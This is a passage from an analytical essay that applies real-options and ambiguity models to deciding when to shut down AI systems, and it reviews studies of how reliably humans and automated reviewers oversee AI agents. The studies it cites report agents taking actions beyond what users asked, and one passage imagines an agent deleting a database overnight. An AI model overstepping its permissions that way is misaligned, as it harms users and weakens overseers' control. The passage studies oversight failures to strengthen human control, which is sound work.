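A shutdown order may also take time to work, for example because the old claims desk needs three months to hire staff. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) shows that when an investment pays a lump sum that grows at rate *μ* and arrives after a delay *δ*, the investment threshold is multiplied by *e* to the power −*μδ*. This result can change when the investor also doubts the probabilities. If the payoff grows at 10% a year, a one-year delay lowers the threshold by about a tenth, because the investor can count on some growth in the meantime.

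The same adjustment applies to the abandonment threshold. With zero average growth, delay makes the switch less valuable but doesn't change when to use it. If the system loses value at a rate of 20% a year, a six-month delay raises the threshold by about a tenth, so the overseer should order the shutdown sooner.

Delay is more serious when the danger is growing. Suppose the monthly chance of disaster from a dangerous system is 2% now but rises by a tenth each month as people give it more access. If an order takes three months to work, the overseer has to judge the risk three months ahead, and the limit on today's risk falls from 5% to 3.8%. If an alarm suddenly raises *p* to 50%, each month between the order and its effect brings an expected net loss of 9. It helps if the overseer can cancel an order before it takes effect, because they can then start preparing the fallback early and keep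 both choices open.

### Do people stop when they should?

*Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* tested the options model in the laboratory on students and professional traders. Their choices were broadly consistent with the model, including the bad-news principle. But those were decisions about investing, and managers of a real project have to work out the payoffs and probabilities themselves.

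Firms often seem to stop late. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since an owner who follows the abandonment threshold also bears losses for a while. Showing that a firm stopped too late requires knowing what it could reasonably have expected at the time.

Adner and Levinthal give reasons to think that many firms miss the right moment to stop a project. A manager can always try to improve a project, whereas the holder of a share option can see the share's market price but can't do anything to improve the share. A failed trial shows only that the project failed with that budget, in that market and by that date. More money or different customers might still make it work, so nobody can prove that it is hopeless. This argument for carrying on is especially easy to make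 with AI, because a disappointing claims system might always do better with the supplier's next model.

The people involved also have different interests. Adner and Levinthal distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with twenty projects holds options and can easily drop one. The manager of a single project knows less about the alternatives and may suffer professionally if it closes. One technology firm they spoke to had a "death row" of projects that it had formally recognised should end but that kept getting reprieves.

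A delay can be rational for the person who decides but still bad for others. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep projects alive because abandoning them would suggest a lack of ability. When a public shock forces some projects to close regardless of their managers' ability, many other managers close theirs too, because doing so then reveals less about them. The prospect of such a shock encourages further delay. A company with a faulty AI system might similarly put off shutting it down until a scandal affects its whole industry.

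Money already spent can have a similar effect even when no one reasons badly. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this rational escalation. Suppose a firm has spent 80 of the 100 it expected a system to cost when it learns that the system will be worth only 40. Finishing it costs another 20, so the firm should carry on, although it would not have started had it known.

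Firms can also stop too early. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* quotes earlier work on managers who drop options that would have given them an advantage. But Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models research with unpredictable discoveries and shows that it can be optimal for a firm to stop while it still expects a profit. Premature shutdowns are probably harder to detect than late ones, because nobody sees what the system would have earned.

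The replies to Adner and Levinthal disagree about how common late abandonment is. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that it occurs mainly outside unregulated, profit-making firms. If so, a government office may find it harder to abandon a bad AI system than an insurer. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because organisations that ignore valuable options do badly. This is plausible for decisions that firms make often, but less reassuring for rare AI disasters, which give an organisation few chances to learn and may mostly harm other people.

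### Thresholds fixed in advance

Adner and Levinthal propose limiting a project from the start with milestones, strict deadlines and a defined market, so that a team can't keep a failing system going by finding a new purpose for it. But the team may also have to give up a good idea it discovers along the way. Adner and Levinthal therefore think options reasoning works better for well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory, than for open-ended technology.

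In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that criteria set at the start can reflect only what people knew then. A surprising result may show that the criteria were wrong. They also argue that organisations have other ways to end projects, including public limits on spending, regular evaluations, and having someone other than the person who started the project evaluate it. They describe a field study of the baggage system at Denver's airport that divided the retreat from the project into four steps. Comparing the project's value with earlier expectations was only one part of the process.

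McGrath also worked with a team that had planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth wireless services. The team redesigned the plan to start with small markets and test its assumptions cheaply. The company later closed the venture as an independent business and moved the work into an existing unit. Staging the investment made this easier because the company had sunk less money, and it did not require a rigid rule about when to stop.

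In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) answered that their critics treated a strategic trade-off as a simple implementation problem. An organisation that wants to abandon projects efficiently has to accept losing some discoveries.

The hazard model illustrates both sides of this dispute. A company might adopt the 5% limit when its system yields 1 a month. If the yield rises to 3, the correct limit becomes 15%, and the old rule would stop a system worth running. If the possible loss rises to 5,000 instead, the correct limit falls to 1%, and the old rule would allow too much risk. The company could commit to the formula and update its inputs, but managers who want to keep the system running would then argue about the inputs.

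AI developers have written thresholds into their safety frameworks, mostly for what a model can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety standards for them in time. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold. Under this approach, serious doubt is enough to trigger action, so the developer doesn't have to prove failure first.

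OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception may be justified, but it can loosen the threshold just when competition makes the company most eager to continue.

These thresholds mostly trigger extra safeguards or a delay, so a developer could meet all of them and still have no rule for switching off a system already in use. For that decision, a fixed threshold should probably trigger a pause. A false alarm then does little harm, so it matters less that the number is slightly out of date. People can use what they have learned since the start to decide whether to restart the system or abandon it. The managers who depend on the system will usually want to restart it, so somebody else should decide.

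## What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

The calculations so far depend on probabilities that people may disagree about widely. In the hazard model, where a dangerous system has a 2% monthly chance of causing a disaster, the overseer should pause the system once the probability that it is dangerous passes 5%. If one engineer puts the monthly chance at 0.5% and another puts it at 10%, the limit becomes 20% for the first and 1% for the second. Averaging the two estimates works only if somebody knows how much weight to give each engineer.

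### A set of distributions

Suppose the system's value relative to the fallback is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 20, but the overseer doubts the mean. The overseer could treat the mean itself as normally distributed around 10, with a standard deviation of 10. The two layers of uncertainty combine into a single distribution with a standard deviation of 22.4. This raises the value of the switch from 3.96 to 4.80, and the value of deploying with it from 13.96 to 14.80. Treated this way, the doubt only adds risk, and an overseer with a perfect switch gains from the added risk.

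Now suppose the overseer believes that the mean lies between 0 and 20 but can't say which values are more likely. Under this model uncertainty, or ambiguity, the overseer no longer has a single distribution, and the expected value of running the system could be anything from 0 to 20.

Ellsberg (1961) showed why the difference between known and unknown probabilities matters with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they usually prefer the first urn for black too. No single probability can explain both choices, because the chance of drawing red from the second urn would have to be both below and above one half.

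Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave the best-known rule for such cases an axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The decision-maker values each choice *f* by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution *q* in a set *Q*,

value of *f* = min E*q*[*u*(*f*)], with the minimum taken over all *q* in *Q*,

and picks the choice with the highest value. This is the worst-case rule, and the adaptive speed limit for new technologies rests on similar reasoning. It differs from simply adopting a gloomy forecast, because the least favourable distribution depends on the choice. For a bet on red it is an urn with few red balls, and for a bet on black it is an urn with few black ones.

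### Risk and ambiguity have opposite effects on value

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002; journal version 2007) compares the two kinds of uncertainty for a firm that owns a patent. To use the patent, the firm must build a factory that has no other use. It can build now or wait a period to see whether the market booms or slumps.

Invented figures illustrate their argument. The factory costs 100 and earns 35 in the first period if the firm builds at once. In the second period it earns 180 in a boom and 40 in a slump, and there is no discounting. A firm that waits builds only in a boom.

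| | Build now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom and slump equally likely | 45 | 40 | Build |
| More risk: profits of 200 or 20 | 45 | 50 | Wait |
| Ambiguity: chance of a boom between 40% and 60% | 31 | 32 | Wait |

More risk raises the value of the patent from 45 to 50, because a firm that waits can profit from the bigger boom and avoid the deeper slump. Ambiguity lowers the value from 45 to 32. Both lead the firm to wait. Risk does so by making waiting more valuable. Ambiguity makes both choices less valuable, but it lowers the value of building more, because a firm that waits and sees a slump loses nothing.

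Nishimura and Ozaki then let profits change continuously, following geometric Brownian motion with growth rate *μ* and volatility *σ*. The firm also considers other probability distributions, but only those under which the same events are impossible. Girsanov's theorem implies that these alternatives have the same volatility and differ only in growth. If *κ* measures the amount of ambiguity, growth can be anything from *μ* − *κσ* to *μ* + *κσ*, and a firm using the worst-case rule plans for *μ* − *κσ*. Higher volatility widens this range, so it affects the firm's valuation even if the firm doesn't mind risk.

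Suppose profits are now 1 a year, with growth of 5%, volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 10%, and the factory costs 10. Without ambiguity, the patent is worth 10.5 and the firm should build when profits reach 1.32. Raising volatility to 30% increases these figures to 11.2 and 1.65. If volatility stays at 20% but growth may be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the patent is worth only 5.1, and the firm should build when profits reach 1.40.

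Greater ambiguity can also lead a firm to invest less. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020) show this in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, using the same band of growth rates for a firm that can add capacity but never remove it.

### Does doubt bring a shutdown forward?

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about timing. In their example, an investor can make a one-time payment of 145 for a project worth 100 today. In each of the next two periods, the project's value rises or falls by half. The investor is very impatient and values a payment one period away at only a fifth of its amount.

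If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the investor works backward as follows:

- After two rises the project is worth 225, so investing gains 80.
- After one rise it is worth 150. Investing then gains 5, but waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits.
- Today the option is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8.

Suppose the investor thinks the chance of a rise is either one half or one quarter, and uses the worst-case rule. After one rise, waiting is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, so the investor does better to invest at once and gain 5. The option is worth 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.25 today, less than a third of its former value, and the investor uses it a period earlier.

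The general result has the same logic. At each date the decision-maker compares the payoff from stopping with the worst-case value of going on. If the payoff from stopping is certain, a larger set of distributions can only reduce the value of going on. In an earlier draft, Miao and Wang prove that the option is then worth less and that people exercise it sooner. This holds for closing a business as well as starting one. If a firm knows what it would get by closing, ambiguity about future profits makes it close at a higher level of earnings than it otherwise would. Miao and Wang offer this as an explanation for the rapid closure of many information technology firms in the early 2000s, but don't test it.

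For an AI system, the result means that doubt about the probabilities can justify abandoning the system somewhat earlier than the standard threshold implies. In the earlier example, with a fallback worth 100 and 20% volatility, that threshold was a yearly income of 2.7. If average growth may be anywhere from −2% to 2% a year instead of zero, the worst-case rule raises the threshold to 3.3.

How well the fallback would work may also be uncertain. An insurer whose claims staff left two years ago can't be sure what a new claims desk would achieve. The published version of the paper, Miao and Wang (2011), concludes that ambiguity can either speed up or delay exercise, depending on how ambiguous the payoff from continuing is relative to the payoff from stopping. The same calculation shows both effects.

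| What the overseer doubts | Shut down when yearly income falls to |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 |
| The system's growth | 3.3 |
| The system's growth, and a fallback that may be worth as little as 70 | 2.3 |

The two doubts cancel out when the fallback's worst-case value is about 82. Below that, the overseer tolerates a worse system than they would if they trusted every number.

Schröder's *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind* gives an extreme case. A pessimist is considering a project that costs 10 and currently earns nothing, but abandoning it might lead to a loss of up to 10. The pessimist sees nothing to gain by abandoning it, although the project is worthless. An organisation that fears what would happen without its AI system might reason the same way.

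This also explains why Nishimura and Ozaki's firm waits while Miao and Wang's investor invests sooner. The firm takes on an uncertain stream of profits when it builds, whereas the investor receives a project whose value is known when they invest. Miao and Wang confirm that ambiguity delays investment when the profits after investing are also ambiguous. In both cases, the worst-case rule favours the choice that the decision-maker understands better. An organisation that follows this rule should usually deploy an unfamiliar system later and shut it down sooner, as long as it trusts the fallback. Regular trials of the fallback keep it in working order and also make an early shutdown easier to justify.

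### The value of the deployment and the value of the switch

In these papers, the option that loses value under ambiguity is the whole opportunity, and the switch is only part of it. The value of the switch is the difference between the value of the opportunity with the switch and its value without it. Ambiguity can reduce the value without the switch by more than the value with it, which makes the switch more valuable.

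In the running example, let the mean lie anywhere within *k* of 10. The figures are again illustrative, and the overseer still learns the system's true value in time.

| *k* | Lowest possible mean | Worst-case value with a switch | Added by the switch if the overseer can decline to deploy | Added by the switch if deployment is already committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
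| 10 | 0 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| 20 | −10 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 13.96 |

The value of deploying with a switch falls steadily as doubt about the probabilities grows. How much the switch adds depends on what the overseer could do without one. If the overseer can decline to deploy, the switch again adds most when the worst-case mean equals the fallback's value. Beyond that point, more doubt makes the whole project less attractive, and the switch adds less. If the organisation is already committed to running the system, perhaps by contract, it faces the worst-case mean of −10 without a switch. The switch then adds 13.96, even though the deployment as a whole is worth less than in the other rows.

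An analyst can easily make the mistake of applying the worst-case rule to the switch alone. The switch pays out when the system does badly, so its value is lowest when the system does well. With *k* at 10, that case is a mean of 20, where the switch is worth only 1.67. If one department priced the deployment and another priced the switch, the first would assume a poor system and the second an excellent one. An overseer who bears the system's losses should compare whole positions, as the table does.

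### Less extreme rules

Few people care only about the worst case. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* (Flor and Hesel, 2011) describes two other ways to model a dislike of ambiguity. One is the "smooth" approach of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in which the decision-maker gives each model a weight, calculates the expected value under each, and averages a concave function of these values. The concavity makes models with low expected values count for more, much as risk aversion makes bad outcomes count for more.

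Suppose means of 0, 10 and 20 are equally credible. Deployment is worth 7.98, 13.96 or 21.67 with a switch, and the mean itself without one. If the function is −*e*^(−0.1*v*), where *v* is the expected value under a model, deployment is worth the same as a certain 13.06 with a switch and 6.91 without, so the switch adds 6.15. It would add 4.54 if the overseer took a plain average of the models, and 7.98 under the worst-case rule. The smooth approach keeps the result from depending on a single model, but somebody has to supply the weights, which the overseer felt unable to do.

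Flor and Hesel instead imagine an opponent who picks the growth rate that hurts the firm most, but who faces a larger penalty the further that rate is from the firm's best estimate. In their model, a firm that dislikes ambiguity more invests sooner. As that dislike becomes extreme, and if expected growth is low enough relative to volatility, the firm invests as soon as a project's value exceeds its cost. Miao and Wang also find that extreme ambiguity aversion can make this rule optimal, since a firm that distrusts every forecast has little reason to wait for better news.

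A third approach gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. Schröder shows that a little optimism can reverse the usual result. A project that earns 1 a year, growing at 5%, is worth 20 at a 10% discount rate. If growth may be anywhere from 1% to 9%, the project is worth 11 in the worst case and 100 in the best. Anyone who gives the best case a weight of more than 10% will value the project more highly because of the ambiguity. This is possible because the loss is limited to the project's original value, while the gain is unlimited. The effect is weaker in the running example, where the best case needs a weight of more than 44% when *k* is 10. Still, a company with modest confidence in the most optimistic forecasts could treat doubt about AI as a reason to deploy it.

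### Plans that people later abandon

Giving weight to both the best and worst cases creates another problem. Suppose an AI system must pass two yearly reviews. It will be worth 100 if it passes both and nothing if it fails either. After the first pass, the overseer may instead retire it and receive 55. The chance of passing each review is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and the overseer weights the best and worst cases equally.

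Today, running the system through both reviews is worth 56.25 at best and 6.25 at worst, which averages 31.25. Retiring it after it passes the first review is worth 41.25 at best and 13.75 at worst, which averages 27.5, so the overseer plans to keep it. Once the system has passed the first review, continuing is worth 75 at best and 25 at worst, which averages 50. Retiring it is then worth 55, so the overseer abandons the plan and retires it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

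Schröder explains that such preferences are generally inconsistent over time because evaluating from today combines the best case with the best and the worst with the worst, leaving out the mixtures. The pure worst-case rule avoids this problem if the set of distributions allows, roughly, any possible first stage to precede any possible second stage. In this example, a pure pessimist would plan to retire the system after the first pass and would then do so.

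The remedy in Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, is to choose only plans that the decision-maker will still want to follow later. They solve this for a put option on an asset whose volatility is uncertain. For the abandonment problem with a fallback worth 100, suppose volatility may be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Their formula gives these thresholds:

| Weight on the worst case | Shut down when the system's value falls to |
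|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 50% | 61 |
| 100% | 73 |

Low volatility is the worst case because a steady system that is doing badly has little chance of recovery. The more someone dislikes ambiguity, the sooner they shut the system down. An organisation that sets shutdown rules in advance, while both hopeful and fearful, may find that its managers no longer want to follow them when the time comes.

### What the set leaves out

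The most common complaint about the worst-case rule is that its answer depends on a set that somebody has to choose. People who disagree about the probabilities may also disagree about the limits of the set. If *k* is 50 in the running example, the lowest mean is −40. An overseer who can decline to deploy should then pay at most 0.17 for the switch, but one who is already committed to deploying should pay up to 40.17. A cautious department could widen the set further to justify almost any spending on a switch for a committed deployment.

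Another weakness of the band of growth rates is that, in Nishimura and Ozaki's version, its width never changes. Schröder points out that the decision-maker can't narrow it by learning. This is hard to accept when an insurer has watched a claims system for five years. A sensible overseer would drop models that fit the record badly, although a new version of the system might make some of them plausible again.

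A more serious difficulty for AI is that the worst-case rule protects people much better against wrong estimates within a model than against events the model leaves out, because no set of models includes what nobody has imagined. Nishimura and Ozaki consider only alternatives in which the same events are impossible as in the original model. Geometric Brownian motion rules out sudden jumps, so their worst case does too. An overseer could use a very wide range of growth rates and still make no allowance for an agent that deletes a database overnight. Huang and Yu's set is more general because it includes different volatilities, but the value still moves without jumps. Adding a model with jumps would account for that failure, but not for the next one that nobody has thought of.

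### Reporting a range

An overseer may be able to make good use of the calculation without choosing between these rules. Rama Cont's *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments* (2006) suggests a way to measure the underlying doubt. A bank gathers the models that match the market prices of commonly traded options and uses each to price a less common contract. The gap between the highest and lowest prices measures model uncertainty as an amount of money, so the bank can compare it directly with the price of the contract.

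For an AI system, test results, incident records and the performance of similar systems would have to replace market prices as evidence for ruling out models, and they are much weaker. Huang and Yu note that real options often have an interval of plausible values for similar reasons.

In the running example with deployment already committed, the switch is worth the following amounts.

| *k* | Lowest value of the switch | Highest value of the switch | Gap |
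|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 7.98 | 6.31 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 13.96 | 13.37 |

A single figure of 3.96 would suggest more precision than the overseer has. A range shows the uncertainty and can also be more useful. With *k* at 10, the overseer should keep a switch that costs 1 per period and drop one that costs 10, whichever mean is right. At a cost of 2, the switch is worth keeping unless the mean is above about 18. People who can't agree on the mean may still agree that it is below 18. If they can't, they know that the next round of tests has to determine whether it is.

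The range still depends on which models are included. If they all assume that faults appear gradually, a narrow range shows only that their results are similar, and the overseer should treat it as the minimum reasonable level of doubt.

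## Can people still use the switch when it is needed?

Most of the calculations so far assume that an overseer who knows what a system is worth will shut it down when they should. Real overseers sometimes leave a bad system on or shut down a good one. They also lose skills they don't use, so someone who can use the switch properly at deployment may no longer be able to three years later.

### What mistakes cost

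Let *h* be the probability that the overseer makes a warranted shutdown, and *f* the probability that they make an unwarranted one. If the system would otherwise keep running,

switch value = *h* × expected loss avoided − *f* × expected gain forgone.

Let *U* again be the system's value relative to the fallback. The expected loss avoided, E[max(−*U*, 0)], is what a perfect overseer would save. The expected gain forgone, E[max(*U*, 0)], is what an overseer would give up by shutting down every system better than the fallback. In the running example, where *U* has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the expected loss avoided is 3.96 and the expected gain forgone is 13.96.

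| Overseer | *h* | *f* | Switch value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 3.96 |
| Makes some mistakes | 80% | 10% | 1.77 |
| Never intervenes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | −5.00 |
| Always shuts the system down | 100% | 100% | −10.00 |

Unwarranted shutdowns lose a lot of value here because the system is usually worth running. For the switch to have any value, the overseer must be at least 3.5 times as likely to stop a bad system as a good one. If the mean rises to 30, they must be at least 52 times as likely. At that mean, if the overseer stops 80% of bad systems, the switch has value only if they stop no more than about 1.5% of good ones.

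Missed shutdowns matter more when a system is expected to do worse than the fallback and people run it only because they can stop it. With a mean of −10, a perfect switch is again worth 3.96. An imperfect overseer might stop the system in 80% of the cases where it should be stopped (*h*) and in 10% of the cases where it should keep running (*f*). Unwarranted shutdowns then reduce the switch's value by 0.40 and missed ones reduce it by 2.79, which leaves 0.77.

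### A human who gets the big decisions right

The formula treats a small mistake and a huge one as equally likely. *The Off-Switch Game* has a more forgiving model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The human lets an action worth *U* go ahead with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)),

where *β* measures how noisy their decisions are. A *β* close to zero gives the rational human of the original theorem, and a very large *β* gives a coin flip. The table shows what the switch in the running example is worth with such a human in charge.

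| Noise *β* | Chance of leaving on a system that is 20 worse than the fallback | Switch value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.96 |
| 5 | 2% | 3.33 |
| 10 | 12% | 2.10 |
| 20 | 27% | 0 |
| 40 | 38% | −2.08 |

The value reaches zero at *β* = *s*²/(2|*m*|), where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation. When *m* is positive, the normal distribution makes a system worth *v* more than the fallback *e*^(2*mv*/*s*²) times as likely as one worth *v* less. The human is *e*^(*v*/*β*) times as likely to stop the worse system as the better one. When these two ratios are equal, the gains and losses from the human's decisions cancel for every *v*.

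This condition shows how good the overseer has to be. Doubling the uncertainty about a system quadruples how noisy the overseer's decisions can be before the switch loses its value. Raising the mean from 10 to 30 cuts the tolerable noise to a third. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with how well it is driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Organisations should therefore be careful about who holds the switch.

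### How well do people oversee AI?

Governments often require human oversight without asking what *h* and *f* are likely to be. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that research supports none of these approaches, because people can't reliably do what the policies require.

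One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, when people do nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Both kinds of error lower *h* if the advice comes from the system people are meant to oversee. If a faulty alarm recommends stopping, errors of commission raise *f* instead.

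People also override good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States have often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which inflated detention rates. London police made the opposite error with facial recognition, judging matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where users of a child welfare screening tool caught many of its errors. Nearly all of this evidence concerns overrides of single decisions. Shutting down a whole system is rarer and more disruptive, and people may be better or worse at it.

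Newer studies look at people supervising AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

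The overall success rate was 39%. If an overseer caught bad systems at that rate in the running example, the switch would be worth at most 1.56. It would be worth nothing if the overseer also stopped more than 11% of good systems. Skill at the underlying work seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

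A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the drop is worrying because an overseer may need the switch after months without an incident.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, let through 60%. Their rules could say "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 114 times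 out of 140, which kept the option to refuse, but they usually approved the action when the agent asked. The actions that the task required mostly went ahead in every group, so the main weakness was a low *h*.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly, using three different summaries of its work. This is one of the few studies that allow a rough estimate of both kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

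| Summary shown | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Switch value at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 0.38 |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | −0.26 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 2.58 |

The last column applies the rates to the running example. The study was exploratory and the tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did so badly on wrong answers. In a follow-up with another interface, people found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and they were more confident when they missed one. Such an interface reduces the time oversight takes but does little to improve *h*.

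Companies are already replacing some human approval with automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how careful they are, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. The software developer Simon Willison describes a comparison that the company also ran, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt was for a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic says that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in that result, because automated review lets customers leave the agent running for longer. In Yan's study, automated review let through about 46% of overreaching actions, slightly more than did people who reviewed each action themselves.

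AI supervisors make both kinds of mistake too. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores them much as the formula above does, by the damage they prevent minus a penalty for their interruptions. The best two of five supervisors prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage over 87 runs. They wrote six to nine times as much reasoning at each checkpoint as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so good supervision can take a lot of computation even when no human is involved.

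Adding a person to an automated checker helps only where the person is right and the checker is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this was true of 8.9% of items, and that simply combining the two judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Given figures like these, an organisation might see little reason to keep its people practised at checking while the automated checker works.

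### How a better checker can weaken the reserve

The worry that automation weakens people's ability to supervise it goes back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents, arguing that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model a version of this worry, and their result holds even if nobody is careless.

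In the model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and the checker sometimes fails. Human skill fades each period unless practice or training renews it. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

The model measures the ability to tell errors from good work by *d*′, a standard index in signal detection theory:

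*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The squares of *d*′ from independent sources of evidence add up. In the paper's illustration, untrained people contribute 0.25, human skill contributes an amount *K*, and the checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

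Extra skill is worth much less when the checker is good. While the checker is working, raising *K* from 0 to 1 lifts detection from 47% to 59% with the weakest of the three checkers, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strongest. When the checker is out of action, as it is a fifth of the time in the illustration, the same increase lifts detection from 13% to 30%, whichever checker the organisation has. Averaged over all periods, the extra skill therefore raises detection by about 13 percentage points with the weakest checker but only about 4 with the strongest, so an organisation with a better checker invests less in skill.

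| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Suppose an overseer in the running example catches bad systems at these rates and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. With the strongest checker, the switch is worth 3.23 while the checker works and 0.15 when it first fails, compared with 2.74 and 2.27 with the weakest checker. Someone who measured *h* only in normal operation would wrongly rank the strongest checker above the weakest for an emergency.

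The organisation with the strongest checker does better over the long run, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether emergencies do more harm than ordinary errors, and whether errors are more common during them. The illustration assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, which is doubtful if the same fault can disable the checker and damage the work.

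The result also holds only if the checker is a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's judgment more valuable, which gives people a reason to keep their skills. The numbers are invented, so the size of the fall from 99.3% to 21.5% isn't a forecast for any real organisation.

### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

Gan and Gan show why retraining people after the checker fails may come too late. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 over the next three periods. To stay at 1 or above until the training takes effect, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the starting level must be the required level divided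 by *q*^(*L* − 1). The organisation can start with less if people already in training will be ready in time.

The organisation could also set a floor, such as always being able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this adds no cost because the cheapest plan already meets the floor. With the strongest checker, it raises costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, which is still well below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker.

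People could also accept more false alarms during an interruption. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection with the strongest checker from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no improvement in skill. In the running example, however, the extra unwarranted shutdowns would cost 2.09, while the extra warranted ones would save only 1.15. The change makes more sense if a false alarm leads only to a short pause.

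None of this works unless the organisation can measure its staff's skill. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that someone has already verified, then testing people with and without the checker. The tests must include clean cases, because a person who rejects everything will find every error. A test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases can show that a team is far below a 90% detection target, but it is too imprecise to detect one period's loss of skill. An organisation that waits for a single test to show a clear decline may therefore act too late.

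### Doctors, pilots and reactor operators

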